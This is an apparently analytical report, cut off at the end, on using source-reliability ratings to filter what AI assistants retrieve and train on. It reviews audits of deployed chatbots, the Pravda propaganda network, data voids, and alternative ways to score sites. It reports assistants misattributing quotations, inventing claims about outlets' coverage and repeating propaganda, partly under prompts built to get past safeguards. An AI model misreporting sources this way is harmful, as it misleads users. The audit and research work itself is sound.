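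Scoring unrated sources as zero by default does the most harm when the best source is obscure. That source could be a specialist's blog for a question about a rare disease, the county's website for a school board election, or a local newspaper in Portuguese for a flood in Mozambique. News raters have little reason to score the blog or the county website, and most of the outlets they score are in a few rich countries. A zero is especially inappropriate for local news, because the local outlets that NewsGuard has rated tend to score very well.

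In the pandemic study, posts linking to unrated sites contained misinformation little more than a third as often as posts linking to "not credible" sites. Unrated sites therefore do not seem to be as bad as the worst-rated ones, at least among pages that people choose to share.

Giving unrated sites a default reliability of zero would be even stranger in a weighted vote. The formula used by Hwang and colleagues gives a source that is never right a weight of −1, so the system would count an unrated site's answer as evidence against that answer. For a yes-or-no question, the neutral reliability is 0.5, which gives the site no weight.

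Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35 and user-generated content a weight of 0.40. A page from an unknown site with a similarity of 0.9 to the question would score 0.315 and rank below a forum post with a similarity of 0.8, which would score 0.32.

A low default score does protect against new sites set up to spread a false story, which have no rating yet. An average default score would let those sites in. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the underlying trade-off. A curated collection contains sources that a service can trust but cannot cover every question, while the open web covers almost everything at uneven quality. A developer could compromise by using unrated pages only when the rated ones do not answer the question, and telling the user when this happens.

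## What audits of deployed AI assistants show

A source filter can prevent only the errors that come from the sources it blocks. For ordinary questions, these are probably a small share of all errors, because AI assistants seldom cite low-rated sites and make many mistakes with reputable ones. The share is probably larger for questions about obscure false stories that hardly anyone but propagandists has written about. No audit has measured this share directly, but some have recorded which sites assistants cite, and others have recorded what assistants get wrong.

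### How often assistants cite low-rated sites

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants in the second half of 2025 on 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles about health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local matters. The researchers asked about each claim in six ways, three as a user checking it and three as a user who believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with MBFC's scores, and used Llama 3.3 to check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement in the answers.

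| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Rated citations that went to low-rated sites | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| The same, for claims about the war in Ukraine | 4.6% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Statements supported by a low-rated source | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Statements not supported by any cited source | 17% | 15% | 14% | 26% |

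For every assistant, unsupported statements were at least ten times as common as statements supported by a low-rated source. Neither figure is a count of errors. An unsupported statement may be true, and the software may have missed some support because it checked only five short passages per statement. But even if every statement supported by a low-rated source were false, removing them all would have corrected at most 1.4 per cent of the total. A filter could correct somewhat more if assistants also use low-rated pages without citing them.

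Unsupported claims also appear in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in the summaries, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Some answers were much worse than average. Disinformation sites appeared in about 15 per cent of conversations with the two OpenAI models and 4 per cent of those with the other two assistants. When Qwen Chat cited a low-rated source, about 60 per cent of the factual statements in that answer relied on such sources. A filter would therefore leave most answers unchanged but alter a few substantially.

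In the 58 conversations where GPT-5 reasoned at length before answering, 0.4 per cent of its rated citations went to low-rated sites, compared with 2.2 per cent in the other conversations. The model determined when it reasoned at length, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. If the reasoning was the cause, developers could get some of a filter's benefit without outside ratings.

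A stricter filter would affect more citations. Depending on the assistant, 13 to 27 per cent of rated citations went to sites that were neither credible nor low-rated, including social media. But mid-range ratings predict accuracy poorly, so removing these sites would probably discard many sound pages.

These questions were all about known misinformation. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo used more ordinary queries. They submitted 11,372 real search queries to Google as if from up to 243 countries, and compared the sites that AI Overviews cited with those in the ordinary search results. The Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites, although they also linked more often to the thousand most visited sites on the web. The study covered only this product, so it cannot show how assistants differ.

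The credibility finding from Aral and colleagues is hard to use as an argument for filtering. They counted MBFC's "medium" sites as low-credibility, and in a sample this large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. MBFC had also rated only 18.7 per cent of the domains that AI Overviews cited and 20.8 per cent of those in the ordinary results, so the comparison leaves out about four fifths of the domains.

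### Errors made with reputable sources

An assistant can misread good sources. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants 30 news questions in May and June 2025. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then assessed 2,709 answers.

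| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included missing links and citations that did not support the text. Gemini often attributed a claim to a broadcaster but linked to another site or gave no link. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 per cent of answers.

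Many of the accuracy problems involved sources that any rater would consider reliable. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity rewrote a union leader's words from a BBC report and presented the result as a direct quotation. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with those quotations.

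A rating filter might have caught a few of the other problems, such as ChatGPT and Copilot citing a Czech site that the country's military intelligence service had accused of spreading Russian disinformation. But it probably wouldn't have stopped Gemini from using a satirical Radio France segment as evidence that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, because the segment was a single item from a reputable broadcaster.

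The study does not show what share of all errors involve reputable sources. The questions asked for the broadcasters' own material, so low-rated sites were less likely to appear than in normal use. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work. A "significant problem" could be missing context instead of a false statement. Still, an assistant steered towards highly regarded newsrooms can have significant problems in a fifth of its answers.

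Assistants seem to have improved, at least on BBC questions. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in the BBC's first round, in December 2024, to 37 per cent in mid-2025, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 per cent. The first round used paid versions of most of the assistants and the later one used free versions, so the switch does not obviously explain the improvement.

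The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 results (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Other teams have published newer audits. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can get the facts right while failing on context and judgement, problems that a source filter would not correct.

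### The Pravda network

The case for filtering is stronger when someone deliberately fills the web with false stories. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). In this audit for NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time.

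NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false stories in three ways and collected 450 answers. According to Daly's article for United24 Media, one version was an innocent question, one was a leading question that assumed the story was true, and one was written as if by a user with malign intent. The chatbots repeated the story in 33.5 per cent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 per cent and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent, according to The Decoder.

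Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article. Even if all 56 repeated a false story, about 95 other answers repeated one without linking to Pravda. A developer that only stopped its chatbot from citing Pravda would therefore have left most of the false answers uncorrected.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8 per cent), but just four of those used the site to support a falsehood.

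The citations depended heavily on the question, as the researchers' appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), makes clear:

| Type of claim | Example | Answers | Citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked | NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | Azov fighters burned an effigy of Trump | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Narrow claims matching Pravda stories | The Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (13%) |

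Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda because of data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover. Established outlets had covered the widely debunked claims, so the chatbots could cite that coverage, but almost no one except pro-Kremlin sites had written about the laboratories in Armenia. If Pravda had "groomed" the models by flooding their training data, the researchers would have expected the chatbots to cite it for all three types of question.

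They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for not publishing the full set. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent, because NewsGuard's average includes responses to leading questions and malign requests, while the reply used plain questions and asked for sources.

The choice of false stories cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers in the reply had concerned the five claims from NewsGuard's audit, the rate for those claims would have been 13 per cent, still well below 33 per cent. The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the remaining gap, and the six chatbots that only NewsGuard tested may explain some of it too. AI companies also had almost seven weeks between the two studies to respond to NewsGuard's report.

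Blocking Pravda sites would have prevented few of the 21 false answers in the reply. Gemini gave 14 of them and never cited a Pravda site. At most four of the 21 cited a Pravda link as support, although the chatbots may have read Pravda pages without citing them.

Grooming and data voids can both be at work, because a propagandist can exploit a void on purpose. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish pilot who Russian state media said was killed in Ukraine. Hardly any other pages connected that name with the war, and several chatbots repeated the story. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda works this way, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

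Under either explanation, a filter would have limited effect. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, concedes that blocking Pravda's domains would not remove the underlying claims, because the network copies them from other propaganda outlets and keeps adding new sites. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same stories from other Russian sources. A broader blocklist would catch more of these sources but leave the assistant with few pages on the subject. It would need to tell the user that it had found no reliable evidence, instead of guessing.

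Some Pravda material also reaches models through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes have cited Pravda, so its claims could pass a filter that allows those sites. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Pravda content also appears in Common Crawl, an archive used in many training corpora. A retrieval filter would not remove what a model had already learned from that content.

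### Newer audits of false claims

NewsGuard also audits chatbots regularly on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate at which they repeated these claims rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent a year later. But its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate at only 20 per cent, so most of the apparent rise took place within a month. A round may cover as few as ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result.

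The chatbots also declined fewer prompts, 31 per cent in August 2024 and none a year later. They repeated the false claim in about 26 per cent of their answers in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, a smaller rise than in the headline figures. The rate was just over 28 per cent in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but its public announcement, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026*, gives no overall rate.

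The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Perplexity repeated false claims almost half the time, compared with 10 per cent of answers for Claude and 17 per cent for Gemini. Yet Perplexity had the smallest share of low-rated citations in the study by Vykopal and colleagues, and Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems in the broadcasters' study. The tests used different questions, so they don't rank the products fairly, but the results suggest that an assistant's citations are a poor guide to how often it repeats falsehoods.

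In the most recent audit, from July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the stories it was asked about, but Bing's debunked fewer than half.

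Claude cited state-aligned media more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, which supports filtering. Bad sources may have caused the failures, but a data void could have caused both the failures and the citations, by leaving Claude with little to cite except state media and little evidence against the story. In a working paper described by NPR, the researcher Morgan Wack found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fits both explanations.

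A site rating also cannot detect a false attribution. Meta AI told the testers that a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video impersonating the magazine. A filter could have blocked those sites, but an assistant that found a description of the video elsewhere might still have credited it to a reputable source.

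Google objected that the test questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. If so, the failure rates are a poor measure of how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. They are still useful for judging filters, which can help most with this kind of question.

### NewsGuard's test of its own filter

In *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (December 2025), NewsGuard reported that analysts gave ten leading chatbots 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations. The chatbots repeated the claims 20 per cent of the time. A system that NewsGuard built on commercial models, with two added safeguards using its data, never repeated them.

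The first safeguard, a source filter, kept the system from citing publishers that repeatedly publish false claims or take part in hostile governments' influence operations. The second was NewsGuard's list of known false claims. When a prompt or draft answer matched an entry, the system gave the model NewsGuard's debunking to use in its answer.

NewsGuard sells both products and ran the test itself. It tested them together, so the source filter's effect can't be separated from the list's. The list alone might have been enough, because it could supply the correct answer to any prompt about a claim on it. NewsGuard's Steven Brill said the safeguards had removed the false articles and "substituted the debunk", and that this was the only data the system had on the example under discussion. Accuracy barely changed in the CONFACT experiment, which tested a source filter without such a list.

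Thirty prompts are also too few to establish that the safeguards work every time. A system that failed on 9 per cent of such prompts would have about a 6 per cent chance of passing all 30. NewsGuard did not report how the system performed on other questions, where the filter might have removed the only page with the answer.

A more informative test would compare four versions of the same model: one with neither safeguard, one with only the filter, one with only the list, and one with both. Some of the false claims would have to be too new to be on the list, since false claims circulate before anyone debunks them. The test would also need to include everyday questions about local events, health and politics. Someone other than NewsGuard would need to grade the answers without knowing which version produced them.

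### When a user asks for a low-rated outlet

Some people want to read low-rated sites, and a filter would make that harder. In *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024), Greene, Pisharody and colleagues studied about 14 billion pages of Bing results from 2022 and 2023. Only about 1 per cent of those pages linked to a site that NewsGuard rated as unreliable.

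Searches for an unreliable site by name, such as "breitbart", made up less than 2 per cent of searches but produced 82 per cent of the visits to unreliable sites. About nine in ten of these searches were followed by a visit to an unreliable site, compared with fewer than one in 200 other searches. Greene and colleagues conclude that moving unreliable sites further down the results would do little to reduce visits to them.

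The study measured clicks and predates most use of chatbots for news, so it cannot show how often people ask an assistant about a particular outlet. It does suggest treating questions about events differently from questions about an outlet's coverage. An assistant can choose its sources when a user asks "What happened at the border today?" If the user asks "What did Breitbart report about the border today?", the best source is Breitbart's own article, even if it is inaccurate, and blocking it would make the answer worse.

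In the broadcasters' study, assistants misreported the coverage of outlets users had named when they could not find the outlets' pages. ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes told users that the German broadcaster ZDF had nothing on subjects it had covered. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's alleged salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge" he had not made one. A filter that silently removed Breitbart's pages could cause the same mistakes, so an assistant that uses one should say when it has excluded the site.

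Alternatively, the developer could lift the filter for any outlet the user names. The assistant would then attribute the article's claims to the outlet and check them against other sources. Greene and colleagues suggest a similar approach for search engines, which would show reliable sites and fact-checks to people who look for unreliable sites. Impostor outlets would make this exception risky. Sadeghi describes Russian propaganda sites that pose as American local papers under names such as the "Boston Times". Someone who asks what the "Boston Times" reported may not know who runs it, so the assistant would need to explain that before summarising the story.

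## Other ways to estimate reliability

Other signals work better than expert ratings for some purposes. Small groups of laypeople seem to be better at judging individual articles, and software can score millions of sites that journalists will never review. But groups of laypeople can't read the whole web, and most of the software was trained on expert ratings, so it tends to repeat their mistakes.

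This dependence also makes the alternatives hard to evaluate. Researchers usually grade a new method by how closely it matches NewsGuard, MBFC or the aggregate rating of Lin and colleagues. A method more accurate than these ratings would then score lower than one that copied them exactly.

### Checking the facts a site states

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to score sites without asking experts about them. They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a fact it states is correct. They worked from 2.8 billion simple facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", which 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages.

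The programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, so accepting their output unchecked would have meant blaming sites for errors they never published. The researchers give an example with eight pages and five programs. Four pages say that Obama is American, two say falsely that he is Kenyan, and two don't mention his nationality. Some programs misread the pages, so the five together return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times.

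To break the tie, the method first estimates what each page really states. Let *R* be the chance that a program reports a fact that is on the page, and *Q* the chance that it reports one that isn't. The method multiplies the odds that the page states the fact by *R*/*Q* for each program that reports it, and by (1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*) for each program that doesn't. Two programs found "Kenya" on one of the silent pages, but the most dependable program did not, so the probability that the page states it is only 7 per cent.

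The method then estimates which value is true. If a page is right with probability *A* and there are *n* possible wrong answers, each page stating a value multiplies that value's odds by *nA*/(1 − *A*). With *A* at 0.6 and *n* at 10, the factor is 15. Four pages give "USA" a weight of 15<sup>4</sup>, or 50,625, and two give "Kenya" 15<sup>2</sup>, or 225, so the probability of "USA" is 99.5 per cent. A site's score is the average probability that the facts it states are true. The software then repeats the calculation with the new scores.

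The method scored 5.6 million websites. Dong and colleagues checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, although only 20 of those had a high PageRank. The method also identified popular sites with poor accuracy. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 per cent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy.

Twelve of the 15 sites that failed the hand check had mostly trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films are in Hindi. A propagandist could raise a site's score in the same way, by publishing many correct birthdays beside a few false stories. Copying between sites is a more serious weakness, as it is for weighted votes among retrieved sources, and the method had no way to detect it across billions of pages. Much political reporting also can't be reduced to a subject, a property and a value.

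### Asking a crowd about each article

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* rejected publisher ratings as too coarse to classify individual articles. It asked 1,128 Americans to rate articles that Facebook's systems had selected, mainly because they were popular, concerned politics or health, or looked likely to be false. Participants read only the headline and opening, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article.

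Fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When participants could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight laypeople, balanced by party, correlated with the average of three fact-checkers at 0.58, and that of 22 laypeople at 0.66. Comparing these figures with 0.62 slightly overstates how well the laypeople did, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than the rating of any one of them. If all fact-checkers were equally reliable, a fourth would correlate with that average at about 0.72. Even so, 22 laypeople who had spent a few moments on an article agreed with the fact-checkers' average almost as closely as a professional who had investigated it would.

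With 26 raters, the crowd scored a randomly chosen true article above one that was not true 86 per cent of the time. The figure was at least 90 per cent when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 to 78 per cent when they disagreed. On the same measure, NewsGuard's pass-or-fail verdicts would achieve about 55 per cent in the political study by Park and colleagues, with ties broken at random. The gap is large, although the two studies used different articles. Hiding the publisher's name from participants lowered the correlation between their ratings and the fact-checkers' by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the crowd's skill did not come from recognising the source.

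Systems that let anyone flag an article are vulnerable to organised campaigns against accurate reporting. Choosing raters at random, as pollsters do, makes such campaigns much harder. But the raters see only the headline, so a publisher could still mislead them by putting an accurate headline on a false story.

The main obstacle to using crowd ratings is cost. At 26 ratings per document, the 3.15 billion web documents in Dolma 3's final mix would need 82 billion ratings. A developer could afford crowd ratings for a few thousand articles that its assistant retrieves often, but they would arrive too late for the first hours of a breaking story.

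### The politics of a site's audience

Another proposal infers a site's quality from who visits it. In *Political audience diversity and news quality*, Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues combined the browsing histories of 19,298 Americans with NewsGuard's scores. Participants had rated their partisanship from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), and the researchers calculated the variance of these ratings among each site's visitors. A site visited only by strong Democrats and strong Republicans, in equal numbers, has a variance of 9. A site visited only by strong Republicans has a variance of 0, and so does one visited only by people in the exact middle, because the measure captures how much visitors' partisanship varies rather than how moderate they are.

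Variance in the politics of a site's audience correlated with NewsGuard's scores at only 0.32, and at 0.14 when every page view was counted instead of every visitor. The lower figure is still better than the 0.05 for audience size, but far too weak to decide which sites to remove. An accurate magazine with a conservative readership would also score badly, because its readers' politics vary little.

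Fake accounts with varied politics could raise a site's score, so the method depends on detecting them. It also requires knowing users' politics, which social media companies can often infer but most AI developers can't. Some public data exist, such as DomainDemo, which *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses. DomainDemo profiles the Twitter audiences of more than 129,000 domains, about 11 times as many as the aggregate rating covers, but its data end in 2022, so it doesn't cover newer sites.

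### Links between sites

Reliable sites tend to link to one another, and so do unreliable ones. Burdisso and colleagues used this pattern to spread known ratings through a network of about 17,000 news sites. In one version of their method, site *s* has the score

ρ(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′, *s*) ρ(*s*′),

where *r* is 1 for a site known to be reliable, −1 for one known to be unreliable and 0 for any other. *P*(*s*′, *s*) is the share of site *s*′'s links that lead to *s*, and γ reduces the influence of distant sites. Suppose an unrated site receives 10 per cent of the links from a site scoring 1 and 20 per cent of those from a site scoring −1. With γ at 0.4, its score is 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.04, and the method classes it as unreliable.

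The paper's abstract reports a correlation of 0.80 with NewsGuard's scores, but the inputs for that result included the labels of the 85 test sites. Without those labels the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.54 for PageRank, which uses no reliability labels. On a larger set of sites, the method classified 82 per cent correctly, but labelling every site reliable would have been correct for 77 per cent.

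Links are also easy to buy or fabricate. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (Carragher, Williams and Carley, 2024) describes networks of blogs and spam comments that exist to raise a site's search ranking. The researchers looked for suspicious linking sites and followed their links to unreliable news sites that no one had listed. This helps because fixed blocklists go out of date. Owners can abandon a site once it has a bad name and move to a new address, as YourNewsWire did in 2019 when it became NewsPunch. More than half of the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead when the researchers checked.

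Kondrup and colleagues compared several signals by how well they predicted the aggregate rating of sites held back from training. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and these are the results for December 2024:

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| None (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 |
| Site's name, rated by GPT-5 mini | 0.162 |
| Site's name, rated by GPT-5 mini with web search | 0.158 |
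| Links | 0.128 |
| Text of its pages | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links and text over three months | 0.107 |

The best estimate was still off by almost 11 points out of 100 on average, and by 51 points in the worst case, so a site estimated at 65 could easily belong below a threshold of 60. The estimates would be more useful for giving an unrated site a provisional weight than for excluding it.

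Links also change quickly. Only 19 per cent of the links in the three monthly snapshots appeared in all three. In a separate test on a much larger set of sites, most of them from lists used to detect phishing, the accuracy of a model trained only on October's links fell from 73 per cent in October to 47.5 per cent in November. A model that also used text stayed at 81 per cent.

*Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) connects sites that people posted in the same Telegram chats more often than chance would predict, rather than sites that link to each other. Its best model sorted sites into three levels of reliability with 63 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for a model that used only text and 36 per cent for guessing. That model recognised only 101 of the 171 unreliable sites in the test. Someone could probably mislead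 it by posting a hoax site alongside Reuters in many chats.

### Language models as raters

Asking a language model to rate a site costs almost nothing, but the answers match expert ratings only moderately. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.81 on average, but with experts' ratings at only 0.59. A later version covered nine models and found correlations of 0.79 and 0.50, according to Eldifrawi and colleagues. The models evidently share errors that the experts don't make, so combining several models' ratings would not remove those errors.

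All eight models favoured liberal sources by default. When Yang and Menczer told a model to answer as a supporter of one party, its ratings shifted towards that party's side, so whoever writes the instructions can change the results. Larger models more often declined to rate a site for lack of information, while smaller ones were more likely to make something up. In the test by Kondrup and colleagues, the model declined to rate 20 to 40 per cent of sites when it had no web search, but only about 5 per cent when it did.

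Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, asked three models to judge the reliability of 2,302 news sites from their homepages. The models failed 85 to 97 per cent of the sites that NewsGuard fails, but GPT-4o mini also failed a third of those that NewsGuard passes. By NewsGuard's standard, all three wrongly failed right-leaning sites substantially more often than others. If NewsGuard's ratings are biased against the right, these models would add to that bias.

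The models often cited neutral language and local news as reasons for good ratings. A Russian site posing as an American local paper has both, so a homepage may be easier to fake than a record of accurate reporting.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between a model's internal estimate of credibility and MBFC's ratings, but it covers only eight news brands, and the uncertainty range is 0.26 to 1.00. When Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to place 60 sites, half of them new, in MBFC's three credibility levels from its own knowledge, it was right 56 per cent of the time.

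Asking a model more detailed questions may help with established sites. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes a method of questioning a model about each outlet using expert fact-checkers' criteria. In a test by Eldifrawi and colleagues, the method matched MBFC's factual ratings 85 per cent of the time, but most of its errors were on new sites. MBFC publishes its ratings online, so a model may have memorised some of them during pretraining.

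### Classifiers that read the article

A classifier that can recognise quality in the text doesn't need to know which site an article came from. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* used 1.4 million articles from 579 sites. The researchers labelled each one "high" or "low" according to whether its site's aggregate rating was above or below the median of 0.83. Their best model read roughly the first 200 words of an article and predicted its label correctly 87 per cent of the time.

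That figure probably overstates how well the classifier would work on a new site. The researchers divided the articles into five parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. They balanced the parts by label but report no step to keep each site's articles together. With about 2,400 articles per site, nearly every test article would have come from a site that was also in the training data. The classifier could then score well by learning to match each outlet's house style, such as its dateline format, to that outlet's "high" or "low" label.

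Results on unfamiliar sites are much weaker. In the study by Kondrup and colleagues, using text reduced the average error by only about 30 per cent compared with a constant guess, and the text-only model of Keßler and colleagues was right 55 per cent of the time. These were different tasks, so the 87 per cent figure isn't directly comparable. Repeating the original experiment with whole sites held back from training would show how well its result holds for unfamiliar sites.

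Even a classifier that passed that test might not detect inaccurate articles. Every article from a site had the same label, so training never rewarded the model for distinguishing a site's good articles from its bad ones. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not check facts. The cutoff also put a respectable outlet with a score of 0.82 in the same class as Natural News, which scored 0.00. A propagandist could probably defeat the classifier by asking a chatbot to rewrite a false story in the style of a news agency.

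### Building a site's rating from its articles

Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, which checks articles against search results, avoids some of these problems because it is never given the site's name. It gives each article a weight of 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of years between that article and the site's newest one, so an article from the previous year counts half as much as one from the latest year. This weighting raised agreement with MBFC's credibility ratings from 83 to 88 per cent.

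The system did even better on the 60 sites that GPT-5.5 had done poorly on, matching MBFC on 92 per cent of them. All the articles from those sites appeared after the release of Llama 3.3, the model doing the checking, so it could not have memorised them.

Giving recent articles more weight keeps a rating current as a site improves or declines, but it can give one article too much influence. The data for the site act.tv included four articles from 2016 and one from 2025, and the 2025 article received 71 per cent of the total weight. Llama wrongly classified that article as factual, which raised the site's rating from medium to high. A site's owner could exploit this weighting by publishing accurate articles for a year before an election.

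### How the alternatives compare

| Signal | Coverage | Cost | Evidence on single articles | Independence from expert raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Thousands of sites | High per site | Weak, except for the best and worst sites | – |
| Checked facts | 5.6 million sites in 2015 | Heavy computing | Simple facts only | High |
| Lay crowds | Any article, but few at a time | About 26 ratings per article | Strong | High |
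| Audience diversity | Sites with enough visitors of known politics | Low for a social network | None | High |
| Links | Potentially tens of millions of sites | Low | None | Low, because known ratings are the starting point |
| Language model given a site's name | Sites the model knows | Very low | None | Doubtful |
| Text classifier | Any article | Very low | None, because labels were per site | Very low |
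| Article checks over time | Sites with about eight or more articles | A search and several model queries per article | Good agreement with human annotators | Partial, because MBFC's ratings train the last step |

For pretraining, inexpensive methods that learn from existing ratings could rate sites that no expert has reviewed, but they would also reproduce any bias in those ratings. Someone who distrusts NewsGuard or MBFC has little reason to prefer a classifier trained to imitate them.

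In retrieval, judging individual articles is a better option than estimating site ratings. The system of Eldifrawi and colleagues already judges each article before it rates the site, so a chatbot choosing among ten pages could use those verdicts and keep the accurate articles from a low-rated site. The checks would make each answer slower and more expensive, and they would work badly in a data void, where the search for evidence might return only copies of the false story. In that case, the site's poor rating may be the only warning.

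## Whether filtering builds contestable judgments into models

A source filter builds disputed judgments into a model. This is a serious objection to choosing pretraining data by one company's overall score, because users can't see or undo that choice. The objection is much weaker if the developer discloses a retrieval filter and uses it to remove only sites that nearly every rater gives a failing score.

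### The objection and its replies

The objection has four steps:

1. A rating contains choices about which errors and practices count, and how much.
2. A filter applies those choices to everyone who uses the model, and few users know about it.
3. Many users would reject the choices if they did know.
4. A general-purpose model should not adopt judgments that many of its users would reject.

Ratings include choices that no experiment could prove right, such as NewsGuard's decision to give 12.5 points for correcting errors and 5 for naming writers. These choices matter to a filter only if they change which sites pass, which a developer can check by recalculating the scores with different weights. A site that fails every criterion scores zero under any weighting, but a site near 60 may pass under one and fail under another. The disputed choices therefore matter most in the middle of the scale,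 where ratings are also worst at predicting accuracy.

A crawl without a reliability filter also reflects choices that users never see and didn't agree to. Olmo's developers kept about one page in 80, partly by favouring text that resembled popular explanations on Reddit, and publishers who block crawlers also affect what remains. This shows that leaving ratings out is not neutral, but it doesn't show that adding them is an improvement. On its own, the same argument would equally justify filtering by the opinions of the party in power.

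The number of models that use the same rater also matters. Suppose each rater wrongly fails one sound outlet in ten. If five assistants share a rater, a tenth of sound outlets will be missing from all five. If each assistant uses a different rater and the raters make mistakes independently, only one sound outlet in 100,000 will be missing from all five. Real raters share some errors, so that figure would be higher in practice, but users could still avoid some mistakes by switching assistants.

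A judgment can't be disqualified just because many users would reject it. Some people reject the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, and a model that deferred to them would be less truthful. The objection holds only for choices that people could reject without getting any facts wrong, and some of the raters' choices are like this. Two people could agree on all the facts about what a site has published and still disagree about whether mixing news with opinion makes it unreliable. They would find it much harder to disagree about whether a site that regularly invents events is unreliable.

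The last step would also rule out too much, because almost any answer about the causes of a war or the safety of a drug relies on judgments that some users reject. An assistant that retrieves pages can at least tell the user whose judgment it is relying on, which a pretrained model usually can't do.

### An outlet that hides its owner

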